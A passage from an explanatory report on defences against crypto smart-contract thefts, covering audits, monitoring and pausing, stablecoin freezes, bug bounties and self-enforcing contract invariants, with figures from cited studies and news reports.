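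Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, found a similar mismatch between 23,818 published audit findings and the causes of losses. Stolen keys, phishing and social engineering caused about half of all losses but hardly appear in the findings, because auditors mostly review source code. ERC-7512, a draft Ethereum standard from 2023, would record on the chain which code an audit covered and when, so users could at least check a project's claim to have been audited.

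### Pausing contracts and freezing money

A monitoring service can watch for suspicious transactions and alert someone with the power to pause a contract, but the response has to be very quick. White reports in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that K3 Capital paused its investment vault 40 minutes after the thieves' first transaction. By then copycats had joined in, and nearly all of the $3.43 million had gone within minutes. An automatic pause could be faster, but a false alarm would lock out ordinary users. There seems to be no published study of how much money monitoring has saved.

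Pausing can be disruptive even when the alarm is real. After the withdrawal from Liquid, its operators stopped transfers to and from Bitcoin, and the network stopped producing blocks. This may have prevented further losses, but it also kept everyone else from using the network.

Some thefts can be partly reversed. About 40% of the money stolen from Binance was in stablecoins, tokens whose value is pegged to a currency, and the companies that issue them froze most of it. Freezing requires a central company that can block anyone's tokens, so it can't recover ether. CertiK reports that freezes and returns recovered $115 million in the first half of 2026, about 9% of the losses.

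### Larger bounties

Larger bounties would narrow the gap between what thieves and honest researchers can earn. *Immunefi CEO Mitchell Amador Reveals What Could Save Crypto Firms Billions* (Bashir, 2025) reports Amador's claim that bounties have saved over $25 billion, more than three times the total losses in Beyer's four-year dataset. That figure may include all the money that each reported flaw put at risk, even though thieves might never have found the flaw or might have taken only part of the money. Immunefi also earns its revenue from bounties. Bounties almost certainly prevent some thefts, but nobody can observe how many.

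The Liquid case shows how bounties can go wrong. The hackers called themselves white hats but took the money before negotiating. *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they returned most of it and kept about $47 million, or 15%, as a "reward". Getting 85% back is much better than getting nothing, but if people who take the money first can expect a larger reward than people who report a flaw privately, more of them will take it first.

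### Rules that a contract enforces itself

The most promising experimental result comes from a technique that is related to formal verification but simpler. A developer writes a rule into the contract, which then cancels any transaction that breaks it, rather than trying to prove that the contract can never break the rule. One such rule cancels a currency exchange if the contract would get back less than 99.5% of what it put in.

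In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule for each of 28 past attacks on Ethereum contracts. All 28 attacks failed when the researchers replayed them against the modified contracts. They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, and 98.3% worked exactly as before. The rules changed the outcome of another 1.4%, so a developer would need to check whether the rules were blocking legitimate users.

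The researchers had a large advantage over a developer because they already knew how each attack worked. Two of them independently spent up to eight hours on each contract, with access to published explanations and working exploits. Three automatic tools without that knowledge found only 2 of the 28 rules. The experiment therefore shows that a simple rule could have stopped these attacks, but not that developers would have thought of it in time. Writing the rules also takes skilled labor, and nobody can add one to a deployed contract whose code can't change.

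There is less evidence for formal verification itself. No study seems to have examined whether verified contracts lose less money than others, and a proof about a contract's code would not have protected Binance from a compromised laptop.

Governments do not seem to have issued guidance or brought an enforcement case specifically about AI-written exploits of smart contracts. Truebit said it was in contact with law enforcement after the theft, but nobody has publicly identified the thief or the tools involved.
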